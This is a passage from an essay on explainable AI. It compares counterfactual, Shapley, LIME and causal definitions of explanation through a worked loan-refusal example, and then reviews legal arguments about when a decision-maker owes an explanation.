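| (actual values) | 3.1 | 39.0 |
| Squared differences, unscaled | 1.5 | 38.4 |
| Squared differences, scaled by each factor's spread | 3.0 | 34.0 |
| Absolute differences divided by MAD | 3.1 | 34.0 |

With the unscaled distance, another student would have needed a grade-point average of −1.6, which is impossible. For the two black students, the counterfactuals from the MAD version changed their race to white and raised their exam scores, which is evidence that the predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that does not change race is not evidence that race was irrelevant. Similarly, a counterfactual about Ana's savings does not show that her arrears made no difference.

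Wachter and colleagues recommend choosing a distance measure to suit the case, and often giving several counterfactuals. Ana would be better off hearing both of hers. Wachter and colleagues treat the factors as independent, because an accurate causal model is hard to build and to explain to a lay person. In reality, though, a higher income would presumably help Ana save.

### Shapley values

A *feature attribution* gives each input factor a number for its share in an output. Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed a popular version, SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Here the members are the factors, and the proceeds are the difference between Ana's output and the output for a *reference case*, the input or population against which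 the method measures each share.

Count a refusal as 1 and an acceptance as 0. Let N be the set of n factors, and let v(S) be the output when the factors in S have Ana's values and the others have the reference case's values. The share of factor i is

> φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

We start from the reference case and change its factors to Ana's one at a time. We record how much the output changes when we change factor i, then average this over every possible order of changing the factors.

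Three factors can be put in six orders. In each order, a single change turns the acceptance into a refusal, and the table shows which one. One column uses a reference case that meets all three of the lender's conditions, and the other uses Ben, who fails only the savings condition.

| Order of changes | Reference meets all three | Reference is Ben |
|---|---|---|
| savings, income, arrears | income | income |
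| savings, arrears, income | arrears | arrears |
| income, savings, arrears | savings | income |
| income, arrears, savings | savings | income |
| arrears, savings, income | savings | arrears |
| arrears, income, savings | savings | arrears |
| **Shares** | savings 2/3, income 1/6, arrears 1/6 | savings 0, income 1/2, arrears 1/2 |

If the reference case is Carla, who differs from Ana only in having more savings, savings get the whole share. The reference case therefore serves as a contrast. Ben's column answers "Why did the lender refuse Ana rather than Ben?" fairly well, and it correctly leaves out savings. SHAP users usually take a whole population as the reference, which averages the answers. If half the population were like Ben and half like Carla, savings would get 1/2 and the other two features 1/4 each, which doesn't answer the question about Ben or the one about Carla.

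The main argument for Shapley values is that no other formula satisfies these four axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the difference between the two outputs.
- *Symmetry*: two factors that always make the same difference get equal shares.
- *Null player*: a factor that never makes a difference gets zero.
- *Additivity*: if one output is the sum of two others, each factor's share in it is the sum of its shares in those two.

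Ana's case shows how the axioms fix the numbers when the reference case meets all three conditions. Let A be 1 when savings and income are both low, B be 1 when savings are low and there are arrears, and C be 1 when all three are true; otherwise each is 0. The refusal score is then A + B − C, where subtracting C avoids counting Ana's refusal twice. The first three axioms give savings half of A, half of B and a third of C, and additivity combines these shares into 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3.

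Anyone who wants a division with these properties therefore has to use Shapley's formula, but Ana may not want a division. If she asks what she could have done differently, she cannot tell from an income share of 1/6 that a higher income alone would have achieved nothing. With Ben as the reference case, savings get a share of zero, although more savings alone would have got her the loan. Additivity also has no obvious connection to her question. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem uses different properties, but it covers only explanations that add up shares, so it cannot show that an explanation ought to be a sum of shares.

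### Local surrogate models

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the complicated one near the case in question. A program generates inputs that resemble the case, runs the complicated model on them, and fits the simple model to the results, giving more weight to closer inputs. The simple model is usually a weighted sum of a few factors, and the user reads the weights as the explanation. Formally, LIME picks the simple model g from a family G that minimises

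> L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

L measures how badly g matches f around x, πₓ sets how much each neighbour counts, and Ω penalises complexity.

Suppose Ana's neighbours are all eight combinations of the three factors, equally weighted. The lender refuses three of the four combinations with low savings and none of the others, so the weight on savings is 3/4. It refuses two of the four combinations with a low income and one of the other four, so the weight on income is 1/4. The weight on arrears is also 1/4.

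If we shrink the neighbourhood to Ana and the three people who differ from her in exactly one factor, only the person with higher savings gets the loan, so savings has a weight of 1 and the other two factors have weights of 0. If we instead work in dollars and include only people whose income and savings are within $5,000 of hers, the lender refuses everyone in the group and all the weights are zero.

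Lundberg and Lee found a set of weights for the neighbours that makes the surrogate's coefficients equal the Shapley values, and a version of SHAP called KernelSHAP uses these weights to estimate the values. LIME samples neighbours at random, which is one reason *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

| Definition | What the user has to choose | Answers about Ana |
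|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reasons | vocabulary | {low savings, low income}; {low savings, arrears} |
| Smallest reversals | vocabulary, alternative outcome | {savings}; {income, arrears} |
| Halpern and Pearl's original definition | variables, what the asker knows | for the officer: low income; arrears |
| Nearest counterfactual | distance | savings, or income and arrears |
| Shapley values (savings, income, arrears) | reference case | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6, or 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
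| Local surrogate (savings, income, arrears) | neighbourhood, vocabulary, family of simple models | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4, or 1, 0, 0, or 0, 0, 0 |

Each of these answers is correct by its own definition, but a user who doesn't know the choices behind them could easily think they contradict each other.

### Disagreement in practice

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

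Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the fraction of the top k features that two explanations A and B share:

> |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

For k = 1, Ana's two sets of Shapley shares have a feature agreement of zero.

"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compares six explanation methods on models trained on four datasets, covering criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. Two are LIME and KernelSHAP, and the other four use the model's gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. On the news articles, most pairs agreed on the positions of fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words.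 On the photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, while two of the gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001.

Feature agreement was higher on COMPAS, but that dataset has only seven features. Any two lists of five must share at least three, so the score could not fall below 0.6.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that different methods may produce "differently false explanations" when a model is complex. Another possibility is that the methods measure different things, which fits the study's results on defendants and loan applicants rather well. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over nearby inputs. Gradient × Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along the line from a reference case to the input. The two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair describes what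 a small change would do, while the second also depends on how far the input is from zero or from the reference case. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement, because the study used enough samples for the results to settle, or far more than earlier work had recommended.

They also showed 25 academics and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which explanation in each pair they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

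This doesn't seem to have improved much since. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners in a 2026 paper. About 71% used feature attribution, and between them they used 16 different techniques. Only 29% had chosen a method because rigorous research supported it, while 53% cited ease of implementation or good documentation. About 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The sample is small, and people who like these methods may have been more willing to take part, but that would tend to make the results look better.

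*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement between explanation methods as something engineers can control when they train a model. Reducing it may spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both fail to answer the user's question.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some attributions cannot reliably answer a very common kind of question, namely how the output would change if one feature changed a little. The theorem needs three assumptions:

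- The attribution method is complete and linear. *Completeness* is the efficiency axiom again. *Linearity* means that if the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.
- The feature can vary continuously around the case, and the reference population includes some values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
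- The family of possible models is rich enough to include ones that behave in either of the ways the user wants to tell apart, and are made of straight pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition.

Imagine a user who wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score, and who sees only the attribution. Call the probability of correctly concluding "raise" the specificity, and the probability of correctly concluding "lower" the sensitivity, taking the worst case over all the models in each group. The theorem says that

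> specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 1/2 for both, so no way of reading the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

A scoring model with income as its only input shows why. Suppose an applicant earns $30,000, the reference case earns $60,000, and two models both score the applicant 0.4 and the reference case 0.7. In one model the score rises steadily with income, while in the other it falls until $35,000 and then rises. Completeness gives income a share of 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3 in both, so the applicant can't tell from this number whether a small pay rise would raise or lower her score. The proof extends the same idea to many features. A complete method has to account for the whole difference in score between the applicant and the reference case, but the score can change in almost any way between those two points.

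People draw the inference that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied clinical trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured outcome.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and the models that engineers train may behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues address this possibility with a proof and an experiment. The proof covers a very simple family of curves with a single random coefficient, for which the sign of the attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time. For the experiment, they trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, took 20 test cases, and compared what the attributions implied with what happened when they varied a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing at predicting either which direction of change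 would raise the output or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on tables of data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

Some attributions are reliable despite the theorem. Most methods work for linear models, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) claims that standard attributions fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but it also proves that attributions to groups of features can succeed where attributions to single features fail.

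Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. The 2017 legal paper proposes roughly the same method for checking whether an explanation is faithful. To learn whether another $10,000 of income would have changed Ana's refusal, the lender can run the model with an income of $40,000, and the result would still be a refusal.

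## The argument against a single definition

The formal definitions give different answers about Ana because each of them leaves something for the user to choose, such as a reference case or a distance. Some researchers think any definition would run into this, because explanation depends on too many features of the situation. Their argument has no standard wording, but it runs roughly like this:

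1. *Model*: what an explanation can cite depends on the model.
2. *Data*: how much a factor matters depends on the data we compare the case with.
3. *Audience*: what informs someone depends on what she already knows.
4. *Question*: what counts as a correct answer depends on the question.
5. Therefore, no definition of explanation that omits the model, the data, the audience and the question can be right.

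Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) make nearly this argument in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*. They call "explanation" a suitcase word, Marvin Minsky's term for a word that packs together several meanings. In their view, an explanation depends on what the system can do, what the audience knows and how someone will use the explanation, which they call its functional role. These three factors roughly match the premises about the model, the audience and the question. The premise about data comes mainly from work on feature attribution.

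### The model

Engineers can only build an explanation from what a system contains. The lender can tell Ana about a $40,000 threshold because its rule has one. As Gilpin, Paley and colleagues point out, a decision tree has a test at each node, so an engineer can quote the tests. A neural network that recognises faces has equations at its nodes, which may not correspond to "eyes close together" or anything else a person could name.

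But suppose the lender replaces the rule with a neural network that makes the same decision about every possible applicant. The figure of $40,000 may not appear anywhere in the network, but Ana's sufficient reasons, counterfactuals and Shapley values stay the same because they depend only on which inputs lead to which outputs. The replacement matters to an engineer who wants to know how the system arrived at the refusal, but not to Ana if she wants to know what would have changed it. So the premise is true only for questions about the mechanism if "model" means the internal mechanism, and it is true but trivial if "model" means the pattern of inputs and outputs, since a different pattern means different decisions to explain.

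Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, give a reason to care about the mechanism anyway. Infinitely many explanations fit any one decision, just as infinitely many curves pass through a single point, but only one matches the process that produced the decision. They call an explanation *introspective* if it comes from that process and a *post hoc rationalisation* if it comes from watching the system from outside. A rationalisation may fit every decision so far and fail on the next one, and in general the only way to find out where it fails is by probing. This is a serious worry for large systems but a minor one for the lender's new network, because an auditor could check all eight combinations of Ana's three factors in a minute.

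Explaining the mechanism behind a decision is sometimes not enough. If an autonomous military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, the people in charge will want to know which parts of the image led to the mistake. Sheh and Monteath argue that those people will also want to know how the system learned to make it, because this may suggest where the system will make the same mistake again.

### The comparison data

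PREDICT is a statistical model that estimates a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease over five years, and about a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use it. According to Merry and colleagues, each additional year of age raises the hazard (the rate at which patients fall ill) by about 7 or 8%. Consider a woman of 50 with average blood pressure and no diabetes:

- Compared with an otherwise identical woman of 30, her age multiplies the hazard by about 4 (1.075²⁰ ≈ 4.2).
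- Compared with an otherwise identical woman of 56, which is the average age of the women in the study, her age lowers the hazard by about a third (1.075⁻⁶ ≈ 0.65).

A doctor could truthfully tell a patient that her age raises her risk or that it lowers it, depending on the reference case. The choice of reference case also determined whether savings accounted for two-thirds of Ana's refusal or none of it.

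However, the figure of 7 or 8% per year is the same whoever we compare Ana with. Sufficient reasons don't need comparison data either. Low savings and a low income guarantee a refusal even if Ana is the only person who ever applies to the lender. So the premise holds for questions about how much a factor contributed, which include a comparison, but not for questions about which facts guarantee the decision.

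A defender of the premise could reply that the guarantee involves a hidden choice of data, because it covers every possible combination of inputs, including those that never occur. Suppose nobody with low savings had both a sufficient income and a clean payment record. Low savings alone would then guarantee a refusal for every real applicant, and income and arrears would drop out of Ana's explanation. Darwiche's three white pixels, which guarantee the label "0" whatever the other pixels are, would probably also change if the guarantee only had to cover pictures that someone might draw.

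This is a good reason to consider which guarantee is more useful, but it doesn't justify the premise. A guarantee over all possible inputs is well defined, and getting one requires no data.

### The audience

Gilpin, Paley and colleagues use an X-ray diagnosis to show how the explanation needed depends on the audience. A radiologist needs the visual features, other physicians need the interpretation, and a developer needs the network's weights and activations. Similarly, if a system warns that a patient may be developing heart failure, her doctor will want to see a ranked list of relevant factors and how changing some of them would change the prognosis. The patient is more likely to want to know how serious the problem is and what she should do now.

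One objection is that an explanation consists of facts in the world, so the audience affects only how someone communicates it. *What is Interpretability?* (2020) defends a view of this kind. It considers four philosophical models of explanation, including Hempel's, and argues that under all of them, greater complexity does not make a phenomenon less explainable. A neural network with billions of parameters would then be just as explainable as the lender's rule. On this view, interpretation is a separate activity, and people's difficulty with large networks is a problem of interpretation.

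An experiment published by the psychologist Ellen Langer in 1978 gives this objection some support. When the job was small, people who asked to jump the queue at a photocopier "because I have to make copies" succeeded about as often as people who gave a real reason. If a statement became an explanation whenever its audience accepted it, this empty statement would be one. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues themselves cite the experiment as a reason not to judge explanations by whether people accept them.

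But if explanations are just facts, a printout of all ten billion operations that ResNet performs on a picture is an excellent explanation of why it output "dog". That seems an odd definition, because nobody who asks for an explanation would want the printout. Sheh and Monteath, who also want to keep the source of an explanation separate from its presentation, accept that such a printout is arguably introspective. They add that for all but the most trivial problems it is neither understandable nor efficient enough to be useful.

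The audience can also affect which facts belong in an explanation, as well as how they are worded. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, the loan officer's explanation is a fact about Ana's income, because he hasn't seen her file. Ana already knows her income, so she needs to hear the rule. An objector could answer that the real explanation is the rule together with all of Ana's figures, and that each person simply hears the part they are missing. The two sides would then agree about the facts and about what each person should hear, and disagree only about which of these to call "the explanation".

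I would not put much weight on that remaining disagreement. An engineer who has to decide whether a system's explanations are good enough needs to know what each person should be told, so the audience has to be considered at some stage. Sheh and Monteath seem to recognise this, since they suggest that a plausible explanation may serve someone puzzled by a service robot better than a true one, while accident investigators need the true one.

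### The question

In an example from Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, a self-driving car runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. A developer wants to know how the car interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to know that the car hit the wall to save a life, and a court wants to know who is responsible for the damage. An explanation that satisfies one of them would not satisfy the others.

The example doesn't separate the question from the audience, because three different people are asking. It works better if one person asks all three questions, say an engineer who owns the car and is suing over the damage. She knows the same things throughout, but an answer about the car's sensors still doesn't establish who should pay.

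The lender's rule is a harder case for the premise. From this one line, Ana can work out why the lender refused her rather than Ben, why it refused her rather than Carla, and what would have got her the loan. An auditor can also work out how the lender treats everyone else. Perhaps there is only one explanation, a full description of the system, and each question picks out part of it.

This is plausible for questions about what the system does. But Ana can't learn from the rule why the managers chose $40,000 or whether the threshold is fair, and no description of the car's software will establish who is liable. Even with a full description of a large system, someone still has to find the answer in it.

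The objection does limit the premise. The question determines which facts are relevant, but an answer must still be true of the system. Without this limit, the premise would be open to Kitcher and Salmon's complaint about van Fraassen, that anything could explain anything.

### Does the conclusion follow?

Even if all four premises were true without exception, they would not show that explanation has no single definition. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h on a train travelling at 100 km/h is moving at 5 km/h relative to the seats and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Speed depends on the frame of reference, but physicists did not give up on defining it. They put the frame of reference into the definition. We can do the same here, by replacing

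> E explains decision D

with

> E explains model M's decision D to audience A for purpose P.

This is a single definition, even though what satisfies it varies from case to case. The argument therefore rules out only definitions that ignore context, such as "an interpretable approximation of a complex model", which leaves out who has to find it interpretable. To rule out definitions that include variables for the context, someone would have to show that no fixed list of variables can capture everything that matters, and none of the four premises comes close to showing this.

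Researchers have already proposed several definitions of this kind. *In Terms of Explainability* has one of the most detailed. It calls an explanation a "contribution" to understanding, because people often need several exchanges before they understand something. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, summarise their own definition in an equation:

> Explainability = Reasoning(Transparency | Background Knowledge)

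The equation is only a schema, since nobody can calculate with it. It means that someone comes to understand a system by reasoning about transparent information from it, in light of what the recipient already knows.

The table shows which variables some of these definitions include.

| Definition | Model | Comparison data | Audience | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merry and colleagues | model M | not named | audience A and language L | purpose P |
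| *In Terms of Explainability* | thing to understand, X | not named | a representative R of group G | goal θ, context C |
| Sokol and Flach | transparent information | not named | background knowledge | context |
| Halpern and Pearl | causal model | not named | what the asker considers possible, K | outcome |
| Shapley values | output function | reference case | not named | only through the reference case |

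The definitions that include an audience leave out the comparison data, and Shapley values do the reverse. Combining them into one long definition with every variable would be easy, but it is less clear whether that definition would settle any real dispute.

### What the 2025 definition settles

Merry and colleagues have tried hardest to turn a definition with variables into a test. In *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), Merry, Riddle and Warren offered definitions that they said people could evaluate objectively. Their 2025 paper builds on the earlier paper's definition in terms of audience, language and purpose. A model is *explainable* if some representation of it is accurate, uses language the audience can understand, and achieves the purpose.

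They then require every explanation to consist of a hypothesis about what some part of the model does and evidence that the hypothesis is true. For instance, the hypothesis might be that one part of a model produces a U-shaped risk curve with its lowest point at age 50. The evidence might be the formula

> f(age) = β₁(age − 50)² + β₀, with β₁ > 0

whose slope is zero at 50 and which rises on either side. A patient can understand the hypothesis without following the evidence, and a statistician can check the evidence.

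To explain a whole model, someone has to do this for every part and then explain how the parts combine. A person who knows that one part computes a risk from age and another a risk from blood pressure still needs to know whether the model adds the two risks or multiplies them. Similarly, if the lender tells Ana that it checks income, arrears and savings, she can't work out her own case until she also knows that enough savings can make up for failing the other two checks.

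This does rule out Ana's Shapley shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 as an explanation, because a list of numbers is not a hypothesis about the model. The shares can at most be evidence for one. Merry and colleagues' explanation of PREDICT qualifies. It covers PREDICT's 12 inputs separately, then in four groups, and then as a whole. It is meant for academics with experience of predictive models, so this result does not show that a patient could follow it.

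The definition is less helpful in harder cases because it leaves "understandable" undefined. Merry and colleagues consider a regression with 10,000 inputs. Someone could explain each coefficient and then say that the model adds everything up. This explanation is true and complete, and it satisfies the formal conditions. They reply that it would most likely not be understandable for most audiences and purposes. That is surely right, but it is a judgement about readers, and the formal conditions don't support it. Merry and colleagues set out to replace "we know it when we see it", but their reply still relies on it.

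"Accurate" has a related problem. Merry and colleagues call a claim verifiable if there is a method that the audience accepts as adequate for determining whether it is accurate. They compare this to peer review, where different fields apply different standards. Scientific fields have reasons to be strict, but a loan applicant may accept the loan officer's word. If her acceptance is enough, claims about a model are easier to verify when the audience has low standards, and Langer's experiment suggests that standards can be very low.

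They also argue that ordinary neural networks fail the test because nobody can find meaningful parts in them. A network with four inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output has 336 connections, so there are 2³³⁶ (about 10¹⁰¹) possible sets of connections. A researcher can't check every set, but she might still find a meaningful one, since people regularly solve problems without trying every possibility.

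It may be easier to test whether people understand an explanation than to write a better definition of "understandable". Sokol and Flach propose questioning the person who received the explanation. The lender could show Ana another applicant's figures and ask her to predict the decision. This could also identify people who wrongly think they understand. That mistake can happen even with a decision tree, a standard example of an explainable model under the 2025 definition. Sokol and Flach cite a 2022 study by Andrew Bell and colleagues in which a diagram of a decision tree misled people without technical expertise into thinking that the test at the top used the most important input.

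### A definition based on interventions

Not everyone thinks that a definition needs an audience. The philosopher James Woodward defined explanation in *Making Things Happen* (2003) by what would happen if someone intervened to change things. His definition carries over to machine learning quite naturally. To explain why a model b gives the output b(x) for an input x, we need a general rule G that meets two conditions:

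1. G gives the right output for x, to within some chosen margin of error.
2. There is another input x′ for which the model's output is different, and G gets that output right as well.

The rule "among applicants with an overdue payment, the lender accepts those with savings of at least $50,000 and refuses the rest" explains why the lender refused Ana, because it covers both her case and a case in which she gets the loan. The sufficient reason {low savings, overdue payment} is not enough by itself, because it covers only refusals. The counterfactual "with $40,000 more in savings, you would have got the loan" is not enough either, because it covers one alternative but gives no rule. Ana can't tell from it whether $30,000 more would also have got her the loan.

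Knowing what would have changed a classifier's decision may not explain the decision without a general rule about how the classifier behaves. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel that a classifier labelled "banana". When the shovel was changed to red or blue, the classifier labelled the photograph correctly. A red shovel would therefore have changed the label, but this is baffling until someone suggests that the classifier tends to label mostly yellow pictures "banana".

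This definition settles many cases without referring to anyone's knowledge or purposes, which is an advantage over the 2025 definition. But someone still has to choose the margin of error and the alternative outcome, which is the contrast in the asker's question.

The definition also admits rules that nobody could use. The full model is a rule that gets every output right, so ResNet's 50 million parameters would count as an explanation of every label it produces. Woodward and others prefer rules with more abstract variables. If a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, "it pecked because the paper was red" is better than "it pecked because the paper was scarlet", since the rule about red also covers other shades. But the right degree of abstraction for an image classifier presumably depends on who will use the rule, so choosing an explanation requires considering the audience, which the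 definition leaves out.

### Is explanation just causation?

Amir-Hossein Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, goes further and argues that there is a correct answer for explanations to match. In his view, researchers disagree because they have neglected the causal model, in Halpern and Pearl's sense, of the system they are explaining. He starts from six questions, in three pairs:

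- What explains the distribution of the data, and what factors generate it?
- How does the model turn inputs into outputs, and how do its internal mechanisms work?
- Why did the model make this decision, and why would it have differed if the input had been different?

Karimi then states two theorems. One is that the true causal model is sufficient to answer all six questions. The other is that it is necessary, so anyone who uses a different causal model will get at least one answer wrong.

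The sufficiency theorem follows almost immediately from Karimi's definitions, because he defines a correct answer as one that agrees with the true causal model. He denies that this makes the theorem empty. He compares the true causal model to the best possible classifier in statistics, which engineers almost never have but can still try to approximate. His defense seems fair, as long as nobody takes the theorem as independent evidence that explanation is causal.

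The necessity theorem depends on an assumption about the six questions. If M is the true causal model and M′ is any other in the class under consideration, then

> Q(M) ≠ Q(M′) for at least one of the six questions Q.

The theorem assumes that no two different causal models give the same answers to all six questions. It follows directly that a wrong model gets at least one answer wrong. A critic who thinks that two different models could agree on all six questions therefore has no reason to accept the assumption or the theorem.

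The theorem also concerns someone who wants all six answers, and most people don't. Suppose Ana asks what the lender would have decided if her income had been $45,000 and everything else the same. The lender can answer by running its model with the new figure, without knowing whether higher incomes cause people to save more. But to tell her what would happen if she took a better-paid job, the lender does need to know this, because the job might also raise her savings. For this second question, Karimi is right that causes in the world matter, and that a method that ignores them could give her bad advice.

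Karimi acknowledges that even unlimited data may leave several causal structures that fit equally well, unless someone can run experiments. For a neural network, researchers can in principle trace every cause exactly, but nobody can follow billions of them, so they have to group the small causes into larger ones that people understand. He says that this grouping should suit the audience, and that no single choice of variables is correct for everyone. He also accepts that the amount of causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on the stakeholder's objective. So although his programme accounts well for what makes many answers true, he still needs to know who is asking, and what they are asking, before he can choose among those answers.

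### The call for foundations

Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to work on definitions before they produce more methods. They expect the objection that deep learning also succeeded long before anyone had a good theory of it. They reply that deep learning researchers could see their progress because predictions kept getting more accurate, while explainability researchers have no comparable measure. New methods may therefore just add to the confusion.

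Their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners gives some support to this. Respondents could choose several goals for their most recent project:

| Goal or experience | Respondents (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Wanted to understand patterns in data | 20 |
| Wanted to increase trust | 20 |
| Wanted to debug a model | 18 |
| Wanted to comply with regulations | 3 |
| Found it hard to explain the results to end users | 15 |
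| Did not test faithfulness, or assumed it | 8 |
| Said the methods helped significantly or moderately | 26 |

The last row is a problem for the argument, since most respondents found explanations useful without an agreed definition. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that people got these benefits through informal use that is hard to repeat elsewhere. They also cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. With only 34 respondents, the survey is too small to show which of these is more common.

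Gilpin, Paley and colleagues worry about the goal of increasing trust for a different reason. An explanation can make people trust an untrustworthy system. They compare this to a "dark pattern", a website design that tricks users into acting against their own interests. An engineer who measures only trust could not tell whether an explanation is good or misleading.

Moshkovitz and colleagues ask each author to specify what is being explained and to whom, to make claims that an experiment could refute, and to test the explanations with the intended users. Despite their paper's title, they are not looking for one universal definition. They hold up research on counterfactuals as a model of precision, since it aims to find the smallest change that alters the prediction. They add that a counterfactual can be perfectly faithful and still useless, for example if it amounts to telling Ana that she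 should have been younger. A precise method therefore also needs a purpose to judge it by.

This is close to what Gilpin, Paley and colleagues recommend, although they deny that "explanation" is a technical term. Their evidence is that researchers switch between technical and everyday senses of the word, which doesn't rule out giving it a technical definition. "Work" was an everyday word before physicists defined it as force times distance in the direction of the force, and that definition has been very useful even though someone who carries a heavy suitcase along a level platform does no work on it. But the physics definition doesn't affect what people get when they ask for work in the everyday sense. Ana is asking the lender for an explanation, and a technical definition that ignored her question could let the lender comply without telling her what she wanted to know.

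The most important variable to specify is therefore P in "for purpose P". "Transparency" and "trust" are too vague to test an explanation against. A list of the questions people with a given purpose ask is much more specific, and a lender can check whether its explanation answers them.

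## Doshi-Velez and colleagues: three questions about a decision

A person who disputes a decision in court often wants to know something specific, such as whether a lender held her race against her. *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, a November 2017 working paper by Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, lists the questions an explanation should answer for purposes like this. It came out of more than a dozen meetings of a Harvard working group of legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists. A 2019 revision has a rewritten introduction.

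The group wrote during a debate about whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gave people a right to have automated decisions explained. They thought the final version required explanation only in very limited contexts, but they expected the issue to return. Their main recommendation was to hold AI systems to a similar standard as people for now, so that the law would require an explanation of an AI system's decision if it would require one from a human making the same decision. Companies then couldn't avoid scrutiny by handing decisions to software, and developers wouldn't have to pay for explanations that the law doesn't require from anyone else.

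### When a decision-maker owes an explanation

Explanations take time and effort. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to another doctor might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients, which is why new doctors have to do this and experienced ones don't. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think that society generally demands an explanation when three conditions hold:

1. The decision affected someone other than the person who made it.
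2. Someone could act on the knowledge that the decision was wrong, for example by claiming compensation or by deciding better next time.
3. There is some reason to suspect an error.

An investor may owe an explanation for losing a client's money, but not for losing his own. A gambler who wins at roulette doesn't owe the casino an explanation, because the casino has no remedy and would learn nothing useful from his strategy. The inputs to a decision can give reason to suspect an error, as when a surgeon refuses to operate because of the phase of the moon. So can the output, as when two apparently identical people get different decisions, or the decision-maker's incentives, as when company directors could enrich themselves at the shareholders' expense.

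All three conditions are matters of degree. Strong evidence of an error can justify demanding an explanation even for a minor harm, while fairly weak evidence can be enough if the injury is serious. The conditions also roughly match American civil procedure, in which a plaintiff has to show an injury that a court can remedy and allege some wrongdoing before the defendant has to answer.

Legal requirements for explanation vary. A judge has to explain a criminal sentence, but nobody can make a jury explain why it believed a witness. If a badly designed product injures someone, the manufacturer has to pay, however good its reasons for the design were. In most discrimination cases, the plaintiff needs some evidence of intentional bias before the defendant has to explain anything, but in jury selection, employment and housing, statistics about who gets excluded can be enough.

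Ana easily meets the first two conditions. The third is harder, because refusing a loan to someone with a low income and an overdue payment is not obviously suspicious. She would have a better case if she knew about Carla, who has the same income and overdue payment but got a loan. The third condition is awkward because someone who knows nothing about how a lender decides may have no grounds for suspicion until she gets an explanation.

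American credit law avoids this problem by requiring lenders to give reasons to the people they turn down, even those who suspect nothing, as Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) describe in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. Two of Doshi-Velez and colleagues' examples from American law also require an explanation before anyone has alleged a mistake. A judge has to explain a criminal sentence so that the defendant can find and challenge any error in it, and a government agency has to explain a new policy publicly.

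### The definition and the questions

Doshi-Velez and Kim had written earlier in 2017 that a formal definition of explanation remained elusive. In the legal paper, Doshi-Velez and her colleagues nevertheless offer what they call a formal definition. They define an explanation as a "human-interpretable description of the process" by which a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. No computer could apply this definition, since it leaves open what makes a description interpretable. But it does exclude general accounts of how a system works, because an explanation in this sense has to be about one decision. General instructions for baking a cake, for example, would not qualify, because they aren't about a particular cake.

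Doshi-Velez and colleagues add that an explanation also needs the right content to be useful. It should let an observer work out how far a particular input determined or influenced the output. They put the same principle another way by saying that an explanation should answer at least one of these questions:

1. What were the main factors in the decision?
2. Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
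3. Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different-looking cases the same decision?

A list of the main factors in a decision, ideally in order of importance, helps when the decision-maker must or must not consider certain factors. A court might want to confirm that the child's interests were a factor in a custody decision, or that race was not a factor in a decision to prosecute.

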